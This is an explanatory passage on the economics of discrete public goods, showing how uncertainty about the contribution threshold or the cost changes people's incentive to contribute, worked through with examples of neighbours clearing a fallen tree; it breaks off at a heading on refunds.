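# Public goods with an unknown threshold: how uncertainty changes the incentive to contribute

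## Public goods with a known threshold, and what it means to be pivotal

A public good is something that everyone in a group can enjoy, including people who did nothing to bring it about. Some public goods, such as clean air, come in degrees, so a little more effort makes the air slightly cleaner. Others, such as a bridge, are useless until they are complete. Economists call this second kind a *discrete public good*. Everyone enjoys it if total contributions reach a set level, called the *threshold* or provision point, and nobody enjoys it otherwise. The same idea applies to disasters that a group can avert only if its total contributions reach a threshold.

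A petition is an everyday example. According to the UK Government and Parliament's *How petitions work*, a petition on the official site gets a government response at 10,000 signatures and is considered for a debate in Parliament at 100,000. Each person can sign only once, so the choice is yes or no. Signing is the *contribution*, and its cost, *c*, is the few minutes it takes. The value of the good, *v*, is what the government's response is worth to one person who wants it, and she gets that value whether or not she signed.

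A contributor is *pivotal* when the group gets the good with her contribution and would not get it without her. Suppose a petition gets a response if and only if it has at least 10,000 signatures. If it ends with 6,000 or 15,000, no signer is pivotal, because adding or removing one signature would not change the outcome. If it ends with exactly 10,000, every signer is pivotal, the first as much as the last, because removing any one signature would leave 9,999.

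### The three situations and the c/v rule

In the standard model, each of *n* players decides whether to make one fixed contribution, without seeing what the others do. Contributing costs each player *c*, and the good is worth *v* to each player, with *c* smaller than *v*. The group gets the good if at least *t* players contribute, and everybody knows *t*. If the group falls short, contributors don't get their contributions back.

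From one player's point of view, only three things can happen, which McBride (2004) names in *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*.

| Situation | Others who contribute | Payoff if she contributes | Payoff if she does not | Gain from contributing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost cause | fewer than *t* − 1 | −*c* | 0 | −*c* |
| Pivotal | exactly *t* − 1 | *v* − *c* | 0 | *v* − *c* |
| Redundant | *t* or more | *v* − *c* | *v* | −*c* |

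Contributing costs her *c* in every row, and it brings her *v* in only one. If she is unsure which row she is in, she can weight each gain by its probability:

expected gain = Pr(pivotal) × (*v* − *c*) − Pr(lost cause) × *c* − Pr(redundant) × *c*

The three probabilities add up to one, so this shortens to Pr(pivotal) × *v* − *c*. She therefore does at least as well by contributing whenever

Pr(pivotal) ≥ *c*/*v*

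and when the two sides are exactly equal she is indifferent. The right-hand side is the *cost-value ratio*. If a contribution costs £2 and the good is worth £10 to her, she needs at least a 20% chance of being pivotal.

Someone who is sure the effort will fail has the same reason not to contribute as someone who is sure it will succeed without her, because neither expects to change the outcome. The rule applies to a player who cares only about her average payoff, so she takes no pleasure in helping, feels no guilt about abstaining, and does not mind risk. McBride points out that a risk-averse player worries more about contributing to an effort that fails and less about contributing to one that would have succeeded without her.

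### Five players and a threshold of three

A fallen tree blocks a lane that five neighbours share. They all know that moving it takes three people, and any helpers beyond the third add nothing. An open lane is worth £10 to each neighbour, and turning up costs each of them £2 worth of effort.

To predict what the neighbours will do, economists look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only her own. An equilibrium is stable, but it can still be bad for everyone, because players might gain only by changing their choices together.

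| Who turns up | Each helper gets | Each non-helper gets | Group total | Who would gain by switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | £0 | £0 | nobody |
| 1 | −£2 | £0 | −£2 | the helper, by staying home |
| 2 | −£2 | £0 | −£4 | anyone: helpers by leaving, others by joining |
| 3 | £8 | £10 | £44 | nobody |
| 4 | £8 | £10 | £42 | each helper, by staying home |
| 5 | £8 | – | £40 | each helper, by staying home |

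If exactly three neighbours help, each is certain to be pivotal. A helper who stayed home would save £2 but lose £10. The other two neighbours would each spend £2 by joining and gain nothing. So exactly three helpers is an equilibrium. Nobody helping is also an equilibrium, since one person alone cannot shift the tree and would waste her morning.

Three helpers is also the *efficient* outcome, meaning here the one with the largest total payoff. With fewer than three, the lane stays blocked, and every helper beyond the third spends £2 without adding any benefit. Everyone also gains compared with nobody helping, the three helpers by £8 each and the other two by £10 each.

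Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, showed that when contributions are of a fixed size, having the efficient number of contributors is an equilibrium, whether or not contributions are returned after a failure. *Reciprocity Networks and the Participation Problem* (Dufwenberg and Patel, 2014) restates the result for the case without refunds. If the threshold is above one and below the size of the group, and no player randomizes, there are two kinds of equilibrium, one where nobody contributes and one where exactly the threshold number do. If the threshold is one, a single volunteer can supply the good, so nobody contributing is not an equilibrium.

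The crowdfunding site Kickstarter is in effect a refund scheme, because nobody pays if a campaign misses its goal, according to Kickstarter's *Why is funding all-or-nothing?*. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that every equilibrium without refunds survives when refunds are added, and that new ones can appear. For example, if the neighbours could recover wasted effort, one person turning up alone would lose nothing and have no reason to change her mind. Refunds do weaken the bad outcomes, since a player who contributes when nobody else does loses nothing instead of *c*.

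### Why a threshold helps, and what it leaves unsolved

The prospects for cooperation are worse in the usual model of public goods. Suppose the neighbours were filling potholes instead, and each £2 contribution made the lane worth £1 more to each of the five. Contributing would leave a neighbour £1 worse off than not contributing, whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium would be for nobody to contribute. Yet if all five contributed, each would come out £3 ahead. This is a *prisoners' dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by contributing less, although all would be better off if all contributed.

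The fallen tree is a *coordination game* because getting the good and failing to get it are both equilibria. A neighbour wants to come if she thinks exactly two others are coming, but not if she thinks nobody is. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) describes how fear of crossing a dangerous threshold can turn emissions negotiations, usually treated as a prisoners' dilemma, into a coordination problem.

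Coordination is still a problem. There are ten ways to pick three helpers from five neighbours, and each is an equilibrium, but everyone would rather be one of the two who stay home. Dufwenberg and Patel give the example of a boss who emails the staff to ask for exactly two union representatives, where everyone wants representation but hesitates to reply.

### Contributions of any size

In *Provision of Public Goods*, Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) let each person offer any amount of money towards a streetlight. If the offers cover its cost, the collector buys it. Otherwise, everyone gets their money back.

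In one of Bagnoli and Lipman's examples, a streetlight costs 1 and each of two people values it at 0.6. Any pair of offers that adds up to exactly 1, with neither person offering more than 0.6, is a Nash equilibrium. Offering more would be a waste, and offering a penny less would lose the whole streetlight, so each person is pivotal for every penny she gives. Bagnoli and Lipman attribute the efficiency of their scheme to this sharp drop. When the amount of a good falls gradually as contributions fall, a person who takes back £1 loses only her own small share of what that £1 was buying for everybody.

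Two offers of zero are also a Nash equilibrium, because neither person would pay 1 alone for something worth 0.6 to her. Bagnoli and Lipman rule out this outcome with a stricter test. They first remove *dominated* choices, such as offering more than 0.6, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. They then require each remaining choice to stay optimal when others make mistakes with some tiny probability. Since neither person will offer more than 0.6, an offer below 0.4 can never succeed, and the test eliminates the zero-zero outcome. The remaining outcomes are exactly the *core*, the outcomes that no subgroup could improve on with its own resources. When the streetlight is worth more to the group than it costs, the group always gets it.

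This result is reassuring only if people reason as the stricter test demands, because under the ordinary Nash test the group can still fail to provide the good. Bagnoli and Lipman also assume that everyone knows the cost and everyone else's valuation, which they call a very strong assumption. They expect that with less information people would trade off the size of their contribution against the probability of getting the good, and might give too little.

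The same pattern holds for threats. In a *collective-risk game*, a group that misses a contribution target loses its remaining money with probability *p*. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) contains a short proof for six players facing a known target that none of them can reach alone. If the total falls short, anyone who paid would have done better to pay nothing. If it overshoots, someone can pay less without putting the group at risk. So when *p* is below one, either nobody pays, or the group hits the target exactly and no player pays more than *p* times her starting money. This limit is another form of the c/v rule, since *p* times her starting money is the loss she expects to avoid.

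### Three things a player might not know

The example so far assumes that the neighbours know everything relevant to their decision. Real contributors rarely do, and which information they lack matters a good deal.

Players may not know what the others will do. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, study the case in which every player contributes with the same probability, *q*, and the threshold is known. For the fallen tree, a neighbour is pivotal if exactly two of the other four turn up, which has probability 6*q*²(1 − *q*)². This probability peaks at 37.5%, when *q* = ½. With a cost-value ratio of 20%, each neighbour is indifferent between coming and staying home, and so willing to choose at random, when *q* is about 0.24 or about 0.76. When *q* is about 0.76, the tree gets moved roughly 91% of the time. If the ratio were above 37.5%,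 the only equilibrium in which all five behave alike would be for nobody to come.

*Blockchain Participation Games with Upfront Contribution Commitment* (Zhang, 2026) models computer operators who reserve capacity for a shared task before a random draw decides which of them will work on it. As more operators commit, success becomes nearly certain and each one's chance of being pivotal approaches zero. *Discrete Public Goods with Incomplete Information* (Menezes, Monteiro and Temimi, 1998) analyses people who know the cost of the good but not how much others value it. In all of this work, the threshold is known.

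Under *impact uncertainty*, players know the threshold but not how large the loss is if they miss it. For example, the neighbours might know that moving the tree takes three people, but not whether the council will clear the lane tomorrow, for a loss of £5, or next week, for a loss of £15. If the two are equally likely, the average loss is £10. A neighbour who cares about average payoffs replaces *v* with £10, and the table of equilibria does not change. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, distinguishes this kind of uncertainty about climate catastrophe from uncertainty about the point that triggers it.

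Under *threshold uncertainty*, players don't know the threshold when they choose, but they do know its *probability distribution*, which is a list of the possible values and the chance of each. For example, nobody may be able to tell how heavy the tree is, and it may be equally likely to need two, three or four people. The average is still three, but the possibilities have spread out, a change called a *mean-preserving spread*. Giving every number from one to five an equal chance would spread the distribution further around the same average. Keeping the average fixed isolates the effect of knowing less, since a higher average threshold would itself change behaviour.

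Suppose again that three neighbours plan to come. When everyone knew that the tree needed three people, each of the three was certain to be pivotal, and the two at home were certain not to be. If the tree is equally likely to need two, three or four people, each of the three is pivotal only if it needs exactly three, a chance of one in three. A fourth neighbour would be pivotal if it needs exactly four, which also has a chance of one in three. Uncertainty therefore gives the three less reason to come and gives the other two some reason to, so it can raise or lower contributions depending on the costs, the stakes and the range of possible thresholds.

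## Theory of yes-or-no contributions: when uncertainty raises them and when it lowers them

McBride showed that for yes-or-no contributions, such as turning up or signing, the ratio of the cost of contributing to the value of the good determines whether an uncertain threshold encourages more people to contribute than it discourages.

### How many people contribute

Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the threshold is exactly *x*. Suppose that *C* people contribute and that everyone correctly expects this. For each contributor, *C* − 1 others contribute, so she is pivotal if the threshold is exactly *C*, which has probability *f*(*C*). For someone who does not contribute, *C* others do, so she would be pivotal if the threshold were *C* + 1, which has probability *f*(*C* + 1).

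By the *c*/*v* rule, the contributor has no reason to leave if her probability is at least *c*/*v*, and the outsider has no reason to join if hers is at most *c*/*v*. So *C* contributors form a Nash equilibrium when

*f*(*C*) ≥ *c*/*v* ≥ *f*(*C* + 1)

Only half of the condition applies when nobody or everybody contributes. If nobody contributes, there are no contributors to leave, so this is an equilibrium when *f*(1) ≤ *c*/*v*. If everybody contributes, there are no outsiders to join, so this is an equilibrium when *f*(*n*) ≥ *c*/*v*.

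Suppose the neighbours think moving the tree will take one, two, three, four or five people, with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. The open lane is still worth £10 to each of them, but turning up now costs £1.50, so *c*/*v* is 15%. If two people help, each has a 20% chance of being pivotal, so neither would leave, but a third would have a 40% chance and would join. A fourth would then have a 20% chance and would join too. A fifth would have only a 10% chance and would stay home, so four helpers is an equilibrium. Nobody helping is also an equilibrium, because the first person to arrive would have only a 10% chance of moving the tree alone.

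The group could not settle at two because two lies on the rising side of the distribution, where an outsider is more likely to be pivotal than a contributor. If the contributors are willing to stay, the outsiders want to join. McBride proves that when a distribution has a single peak and no flat stretches, there is at most one equilibrium with any contributions, and it lies at or beyond the peak, meaning the most likely threshold among those the group could reach. As costs rise, the number of contributors can fall one at a time towards the peak, but once *c*/*v* exceeds the probability at the peak, contributions drop straight to zero because no smaller positive number is an equilibrium. With the probabilities above, the largest equilibrium falls from five to four when *c*/*v* passes 10%, from four to three at 20%, and from three to zero at 40%.

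### One average, three ranges

In each of three groups of five neighbours, the average threshold is three. The first group knows that the tree needs three people. The second thinks it equally likely to need two, three or four, and the third thinks it equally likely to need any number from one to five. McBride (2010) uses the same three ranges in *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games*. Each cell below gives the largest number of helpers in equilibrium and shows whether nobody helping is also an equilibrium.

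| *c*/*v* | Cost of turning up | Needs three | Needs two to four | Needs one to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | £1.50 | 3, or nobody | 4, or nobody | 5 only |
| 0.25 | £2.50 | 3, or nobody | 4, or nobody | nobody |
| 0.5 | £5.00 | 3, or nobody | nobody | nobody |

In the middle row, three helpers is no longer an equilibrium when the tree could need two, three or four people. A fourth neighbour has a one-in-three chance of being pivotal, and a one-in-four chance is enough to make helping worthwhile, so she joins. The other three stay because each of them now has the same one-in-three chance. A fifth would have no chance of being pivotal. When the tree could need anything from one to five people, each neighbour has a one-in-five chance of being pivotal whatever the others do, which is too low, so nobody comes.

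When helping costs £1.50 and the threshold could be anything from one to five, a one-in-five chance of being pivotal is enough to justify the trip. All five neighbours turn up, and this is the only equilibrium, because even someone who expected to be alone would go. In every other combination of cost and threshold, nobody helping is an equilibrium. With a threshold of three, or of two to four, one person alone is certain to fail. At £5, a neighbour needs an even chance of being pivotal, and her chance is lower than that under both uncertain ranges.

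The same calculation applies to every other cost. Below a ratio of one in five, the largest equilibrium rises from three contributors to four to five as uncertainty grows. Between one in five and one in three, it rises from three to four and then falls to zero. Above one in three, any of this uncertainty ends cooperation. Because contributions rise and then fall in the middle case, McBride, in the version published in 2006, calls the relationship between uncertainty and contributions "not monotonic".

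The collapse is also harder to repair than an ordinary failure to coordinate. McBride points out that every equilibrium without randomizing remains a Nash equilibrium if people decide in turn and can see who has already contributed. But when the neighbours decide in turn and know that the tree needs three people, the equilibrium in which nobody helps is fragile. It requires a neighbour who finds two others already at the tree to walk away, even though paying £2.50 to join them would leave her £7.50 better off. If the first two can foresee that she would join, they have good reason to come. When the threshold could be anywhere from one to five, seeing others at the tree gives the next person no more reason to help, because her chance of being pivotal is still one in five.

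### Why the upper tail matters

A mean-preserving spread keeps the average threshold the same, so any probability it moves to lower thresholds must be balanced by probability moved to higher ones. An equilibrium with contributions sits at or beyond the peak, so the change at high thresholds affects it much more than the change at low ones. As high thresholds become more likely, a person who contributes when many others already do is more likely to be pivotal. The spread also lowers the peak.

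When *c*/*v* is low, people are willing to contribute for a small chance of being pivotal, so the number who contribute depends on the height of the tail. When *c*/*v* is high, people contribute only for probabilities near the peak, and a spread lowers those probabilities.

McBride's Proposition 2 states this precisely for two single-peaked threshold distributions with the same average, one wider than the other, and a group large enough to meet any possible threshold. When *c*/*v* is at or below some cutoff, contributions under the wider distribution are at least as high as under the narrower one. If the narrower distribution also has the taller peak, there is a second cutoff above which contributions under the wider distribution are no higher than under the narrower one. The two cutoffs may differ, and the proposition doesn't determine which distribution yields higher contributions between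 them.

Proposition 3 closes that gap for many distributions, even when their averages differ. If the narrower distribution has the taller peak, and the two curves cross exactly once between that peak and *n*, then a single cutoff separates the ratios at which uncertainty raises contributions from those at which it lowers them. The curves cross this way when all thresholds within each range are equally likely. The cutoff is one in three when a known threshold of three widens to a range of two to four, and one in five when that range widens to one to five. Such ranges have flat stretches, which McBride's simplest proofs exclude, but he shows that the results still hold if one compares the equilibria with the most contributions.

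The effect of uncertainty also depends on whether the group can reach the high thresholds. Suppose five neighbours know that a larger tree needs all five of them, and that turning up costs each of them £1.50. All five can come in equilibrium, and the lane opens. Now suppose the tree is equally likely to need four, five or six people. All five can still come, since each has a one-in-three chance of being pivotal, but there is no sixth neighbour to bring in. Uncertainty has reduced the chance of success from certainty to two in three without adding any contributors. McBride notes that the propositions can still hold with a few unreachable thresholds, provided that enough of the probability that moves upwards falls on thresholds the group can meet.

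Suleiman (1997), in *Provision of step-level public goods under uncertainty*, had already treated the threshold as random and worked out predictions for the case where its possible values are equally likely. McBride added that the effect of uncertainty depends on what the good is worth. In his example of residents who petition a local government for a project, uncertainty about the number of petitions required brings in more petitions when the residents value the project highly, and none when they don't. His laboratory test gave this prediction only limited support.

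### When a contribution is worth making for the group

The *c*/*v* rule determines what each person does, but not what would be best for the group, because each person counts only her own payoff and ignores what everyone else gains.

If *C* people already contribute, one more raises the chance of success by *f*(*C* + 1). Success is worth *v* to each of *n* people, so the extra contribution adds *f*(*C* + 1) × *nv* to the group's expected total and costs *c*. It is worth making for the group when

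*f*(*C* + 1) ≥ *c*/(*nv*)

and worth making for the person herself only when *f*(*C* + 1) ≥ *c*/*v*, a test *n* times as demanding. Whenever the probability falls between the two, the group would gain from another contribution that nobody wants to make.

This happens to the neighbours when helping costs £2.50 each and the tree might need anything from one to five people. Each extra helper raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points. Clearing the lane is worth £50 to the five of them, so each neighbour's help is worth £10 to the group. But only £2 of that goes to the person helping, which is less than the £2.50 it costs her, so she stays home. In equilibrium nobody helps, even though the group would be £37.50 better off in total if all five did.

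With a known threshold, this conflict cannot arise at the efficient equilibrium, because a fourth helper has no chance of being pivotal and so fails both the group's test and her own. Uncertainty can create a small chance of being pivotal, which may be enough to pass the group's test but not her own. The group's test can mislead when the distribution is still rising. If the tree needs two to four people, a first helper alone adds nothing, even though four helpers together are well worth having. McBride applies the test beyond the peak, where each further contributor adds less than the one before.

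The gap between the tests grows with the size of the group. With five neighbours and a cost-value ratio of 25%, it runs from 5% to 25%. With fifty neighbours who each value the lane at £10, it runs from 0.5% to 25%. The lower end approaches zero because each contribution benefits more people, while the upper end stays at 25% because the contributor's own benefit doesn't change.

A larger group may also face a wider range of possible thresholds. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be any number from one up to the size of the group. Each person's chance of being pivotal is 1/*n*, so the group's expected gain from each contribution exceeds its cost as long as *c* is less than *v*. But people contribute only if 1/*n* is at least *c*/*v*. If contributing costs £1.50, six neighbours would all turn up, but seven would all stay home, even though the seven would gain £59.50 between them by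 coming.

### When more uncertainty leaves the group better off

Greater uncertainty can sometimes make the group better off by increasing contributions. McBride describes a distribution whose upper tail lies between *c*/(*nv*) and *c*/*v*, so that the group would benefit from more contributions than it gets. If spreading out the distribution raises that tail above *c*/*v*, more people contribute, and the gain in the chance of success can outweigh the extra cost.

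The first set of probabilities above, with 40% on three people and 10% on five, is an example of this. At a cost of £1.50 each, four neighbours help, the lane opens with a probability of 90%, and the group's expected total is £39. The fifth neighbour stays out because her 10% chance of being pivotal is too small to justify her own cost, though it is well above the 3% needed for her help to raise the group's total. Moving half of the probability on three to one and five, in equal parts, keeps the average at three and makes every threshold from one to five equally likely. The fifth neighbour now has a 20% chance of being pivotal and joins, so success is certain and the total rises to £42.50. The spread also removes the equilibrium in which nobody helps.

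More contributions can leave the group worse off. In the top row of the earlier table, helpers increase from three to four to five while the group's total in the largest equilibrium falls from £45.50 to £44 to £42.50. When the neighbours knew the threshold, exactly as many helped as the tree needed, which was the best possible outcome. Under uncertainty, more of them help in case the tree is heavy, and if it turns out to be light, some of that help is unnecessary.

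Uncertainty can also raise welfare while lowering contributions. *Revisiting the impact of uncertainty in the private provision of public goods* (Billette de Villemeur, Cea-Echenique and Cuevas, 2022) studies a good that has no threshold but whose cost per unit is uncertain. A £100 donation buys 100 units at £1 each. If the price is equally likely to be 50p or £1.50, the same donation buys either 200 units or about 67, an average of about 133, even though the average price is still £1. In the paper's model, this benefit can outweigh both people's dislike of risk and a fall in total donations, so everyone may be better off while giving less. The mechanism is quite different from McBride's, but it is a reason not to judge uncertainty by its effect on contributions alone.

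### When people choose at random

The equilibria so far assume that each neighbour knows who else is coming, which is a strong assumption if they have not spoken to each other. In a *mixed* equilibrium, people instead choose at random whether to come. In the simplest case, they all come with the same probability, *q*.

A player must then allow for two unknowns, the threshold and the number of others who contribute. For each possible threshold *x*, she is pivotal if exactly *x* − 1 of the other *n* − 1 players contribute. Adding up over all the thresholds that the group could meet gives

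Pr(pivotal) = sum, for *x* from 1 to *n*, of *f*(*x*) × *W*(*x*) × *q*ˣ⁻¹ × (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ˣ

where *W*(*x*) is the number of ways to pick *x* − 1 people from *n* − 1. For five neighbours, *W* takes the values 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1.

As with a known threshold, *q* must make this probability equal to *c*/*v*, and often two values do. McBride concentrates on the higher one because it is stable. If everyone contributed with a probability slightly above the higher value, each person's chance of being pivotal would fall below *c*/*v*, and they would become less likely to contribute. At the lower value, the same increase would raise each person's chance of being pivotal above *c*/*v*, which would increase contributions further.

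The formula gives the following stable probabilities of turning up for the three groups of neighbours. A zero means that there is no equilibrium in which all the neighbours behave alike and any of them help.

| *c*/*v* | Needs three | Needs two to four | Needs one to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When people randomize, uncertainty still raises contributions if *c*/*v* is low and lowers them if it is high, but the cutoff is lower. Going from a known threshold to a range of two to four raises *q* only if *c*/*v* is below 0.24, compared with one third without randomizing. More generally, the argument for higher contributions requires that a spread in the threshold raise the chance of being pivotal at high values of *q*, and McBride finds that it usually, but not always, does.

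When helping costs £1.50, all five neighbours in the group with the widest range turn up, and the group gets £42.50. Each has a one-in-five chance of being pivotal whatever the others do, so nobody has to guess who else is coming. Neighbours who know that the tree needs three people, but who choose at random whether to help, fail to move it about 6% of the time and sometimes send more helpers than it needs, so their expected total is about £41.20. Knowing the threshold is therefore worth more only if the group can also agree on who will help, in which case it gets £45.50.

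McBride gives an example in which players do better by choosing at random than in the equilibrium without randomizing. There are again five players, and the threshold is one with probability 0.54, two with 0.13, three with 0.12, four with 0.11 and five with 0.10. The cost-value ratio is 0.14, so if a contribution costs 1, the good is worth about 7.14 to each player. Without randomizing, exactly one person contributes, because a second contributor would have only a 13% chance of being pivotal and would need at least 14% to justify the cost. The good is provided 54% of the time, and the group's expected total payoff is 18.29.

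If all five instead contribute with a probability of about one half, the good is provided a little over 70% of the time and the total is about 23. Thresholds from two to five are each just too unlikely for another person to gain by contributing, but their probabilities are all far above the 2.8% at which another contribution benefits the group. Random choice produces some of these contributions, but the total is still well below the group's best of about 30.7, which requires everyone to contribute.

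Larger groups find it harder to succeed in this way, even when they know the threshold. Palfrey and Rosenthal write that mixed equilibria "disappear" as the number of players grows. Nöldeke and Peña prove that when the threshold is fixed and above one, adding members lowers both the chance of success and each person's payoff in the best equilibrium where everyone behaves alike. With a threshold of six and a cost-to-benefit ratio of 20%, nobody contributes in that equilibrium once the group has more than 22 members.

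If a tree needs three people and the ratio is still 20%, the chance of clearing the lane falls from about 91% with five neighbours towards a floor of roughly 64% as the neighbourhood grows. Each neighbour's probability of coming shrinks towards zero, but the expected number of helpers does not.

### Risk aversion

A risk-averse person minds the cost of contributing most when the effort fails, because she is then poorer. McBride shows that for such a person the hurdle falls as the number of contributors rises, instead of staying fixed at *c*/*v*.

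To see where the curve comes from, let *A* be the satisfaction she loses by paying *c* when the group fails, and *B* the smaller amount she loses by paying *c* when it succeeds. Let *D* be the satisfaction she gains from the good once she has paid. If the group would succeed without her with probability *p*, she contributes when

Pr(pivotal) ≥ [(1 − *p*) × *A* + *p* × *B*] / *D*

For a risk-neutral person, *A* and *B* both equal *c*, *D* equals *v*, and the right-hand side is again *c*/*v*. For a risk-averse person, the right-hand side falls as *p* rises, so she needs a higher chance of being pivotal to contribute when she expects few others to contribute than when she expects many.

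At the neighbours' original cost of £2, even mild risk aversion can change which outcomes are equilibria. If the tree is equally likely to need any number of helpers from one to five, each neighbour has a 20% chance of being pivotal, which exactly equals *c*/*v*. Without risk aversion, everyone is indifferent, and any number of helpers from zero to five is an equilibrium. Now suppose that each neighbour starts with £10 and that her satisfaction is the square root of her total wealth, counting the lane as £10, which is a standard way to represent mild risk aversion. If nobody else is coming, she needs about a 24% chance of being pivotal to make helping worthwhile, so she stays home. If the other four are coming, she needs only about 18%, so she joins them. The only equilibria without randomizing are then that everybody helps or nobody does.

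McBride expects a result much like his main one for risk-averse players, with a wider spread in the threshold raising contributions when costs are low enough. But the comparison is harder because the spread changes both the chance of being pivotal and the hurdle that chance must clear. Under extreme risk aversion, the whole hurdle curve shifts up and becomes steeper, which makes it harder for a group that starts with no contributors to gain a first one.

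## Theory of contributions of any size, with and without refunds

When everyone knows the cost of a public good, letting people choose how much to give helps a group that is a little short of its target. Nitzan and Romano (1990), in *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*, start from the known result that, in this case, the group gets the good efficiently in every *undominated* equilibrium, meaning every Nash equilibrium that no other Nash equilibrium improves on for some players without hurting others. They then make the cost uncertain at the time people give. The group now often gets too little of the good in every Nash equilibrium, so better coordination cannot fix the problem. For some cost distributions, arbitrarily little uncertainty has this effect, and enough uncertainty always does.

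### What one more pound buys

Suppose the five neighbours have to hire a contractor to remove the tree. An open lane is still worth £10 to each of them, or £50 in all. They put money in a box before they learn the price, which averages £30. If the box holds enough, the contractor removes the tree. The neighbours get no money back, whether the box holds too little or too much.

Let *G* be the total in the box and *H*(*G*) the chance that it covers the price. The *density*, *h*(*G*), is the rate at which that chance rises as the total grows, so one more pound raises it by about *h*(*G*). A neighbour who gives *x* expects *v* × *H*(*G*) − *x*. Another pound costs her £1 and brings her about *v* × *h*(*G*), so she keeps adding money while

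*v* × *h*(*G*) > 1

All *n* neighbours benefit from that pound. If money left in the box is simply lost, the group gains from another pound while

*nv* × *h*(*G*) > 1

These are the two tests from the yes-or-no game, with a probability density instead of a probability. If every price in a range is equally likely, the density is one divided by the width of the range. A neighbour therefore wants to add money only if the range is narrower than £10, which is what the lane is worth to her.

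| Possible price | Worth of £1 to the giver | Worth of £1 to all five | Most they give in equilibrium | Best total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30 for certain | – | – | £30 | £30 |
| £27 to £33 | £1.67 | £8.33 | £33 | £33 |
| £24 to £36 | 83p | £4.17 | nothing | £36 |
| £15 to £45 | 33p | £1.67 | nothing | £45 |
| £0 to £60 | 17p | 83p | nothing | nothing |

When the price lies between £27 and £33, the neighbours can raise £33, for instance by giving £6.60 each. Anyone who held back £1 would cut the chance of success by one in six and lose £1.67 on average. The neighbours give more than they would if the price were certain to be £30, because the extra money insures them against a higher price. According to McBride, a first increase in uncertainty often, but not always, raises contributions in Nitzan and Romano's model.

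When the range widens to £24 to £36, a pound returns at most 83p to the person who gives it, whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to give. Yet if the neighbours raised the full £36, they would be £14 better off between them. The coordination game has become a prisoners' dilemma. The tree is now like the potholes, except that each pound adds a little to the probability of getting the good rather than to the amount of it. Barbieri and Malueg (2016), in *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, study the formal connection between a discrete good with an uncertain threshold and the standard model of a good that comes in any quantity.

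### How little uncertainty is enough

A narrow range did no harm in the table because all the prices in it were equally likely, so the last pound was as useful as the first. A narrow range can do harm if the extreme prices are less likely than the middle ones. Suppose the price lies between £28 and £32, and the density falls in a straight line from its peak at £30 to zero at both ends. Close to £32, another pound has almost no chance of changing the outcome. The neighbours stop at a total of £31.60, where *v* × *h*(*G*) has dropped to one, and the contractor turns them down 2% of the time. The group would be better off contributing £31.92.

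If the density falls to zero at the top of the range, it drops below 1/*v* before contributions cover the highest possible prices, however narrow the range is. Arbitrarily little uncertainty can therefore rule out the efficient outcome. But the damage is small, because in this example the chance of failure shrinks with the square of the range's width. The neighbours fail one time in 200 if the price lies within £1 of £30, and one time in 5,000 if it lies within 20p.

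At the other extreme, in the last row of the table, whether there is underprovision depends on how leftover money is counted. The neighbours give nothing, which is also the group's best total if leftover money is lost. Barbieri and Malueg (2009), in *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game*, follow Nitzan and Romano in treating it as a gain to whoever produces the good. By that standard, removing the tree is efficient whenever the price is below £50, which happens five times in six even when the price could be anything up to £60.

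Barbieri and Malueg note that, by Nitzan and Romano's analysis, every equilibrium is inefficient if the highest possible cost exceeds the players' combined value. In the lane example, the neighbours would need £50 in the box to pay for removing the tree whenever it is worth removing, so at least one of them would have to give £10 or more. She would be paying at least what the lane is worth to her for only a chance of getting it, and would do better to give nothing.

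### Whether smaller contributions solve the problem

In his 2004 working paper, McBride reached a much more optimistic conclusion about money. He argued, as he had in *Collective Action under Uncertainty* (2002), that if a player can give half a unit, her cost halves, and so does the hurdle of *c*/*v*. If she can give a quarter of a unit, the hurdle halves again. As contributions become tiny, the hurdle approaches zero, and people give as long as there is any chance that the threshold lies a little higher. McBride concludes that contributions then cover every threshold the group can reach, and that welfare is never lower than with fixed contributions.

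A smaller contribution costs less but is also less likely to be pivotal, which the argument leaves out. If the threshold has a continuous distribution, halving a contribution roughly halves its chance of being pivotal. When the price lies between £24 and £36, £1 has an 8.3% chance of being pivotal and needs a 10% chance to be worth giving. Fifty pence has a 4.2% chance and needs 5%, and a penny has a 0.083% chance and needs 0.1%. Every amount falls short by the same proportion. Dividing both the chance and the required chance by the size of the contribution gives back the condition *v* × *h*(*G*) > 1, which doesn't depend on the size.

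McBride's conclusion also conflicts with the result it builds on, since Nitzan and Romano find underprovision in a model where people can give any amount. The abstract of the version McBride published in 2006 does not include this conclusion. By 2010, McBride described the equilibria in Nitzan and Romano's model as often inefficient, because contributions fall short or some of the money is wasted.

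The weaker claim, that free choice of amount never lowers welfare, is also false. Suppose again that the price is between £28 and £32, with the middle prices most likely, but each neighbour must give exactly £8 or nothing. Four of them give, because each is certain to be pivotal. The box holds £32, the tree always goes, and the group gains £18. If they can choose their amounts, they stop at £31.60 and gain an average of £17.40. The fixed amount prevents them from giving 40p less in total. In other cases it is wasteful, as when the tree certainly costs £30. Contributions of £8 then add up to £32, while neighbours who can choose their amounts can raise exactly £30.

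### When the average cost is high

Suleiman also lets each player decide how much of a starting sum to give. The predictions for equally likely thresholds come from a strategic model, a cooperative model and a model based on subjective expected value.

The lane example shows that the average price matters as well as the width of the price range. With an average price of £30, self-interested neighbours can raise more as the range widens, up to £35 when it is £10 wide. With an average of £46, they can raise £50 when the range is £8 wide. If the range is any wider, the top price exceeds £50, so covering it would require somebody to pay more than the lane is worth to her, and contributions collapse.

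The average matters even more for neighbours who act together to maximise their combined payoff. If the average is £30, they cover the top of the range until it is £40 wide, and give nothing once it is wider. If the average is £46, they too stop contributing when the width passes £8. When the average is low, they can afford to cover prices further above it, so contributions can keep rising over a wider range of uncertainty.

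### What refunds change

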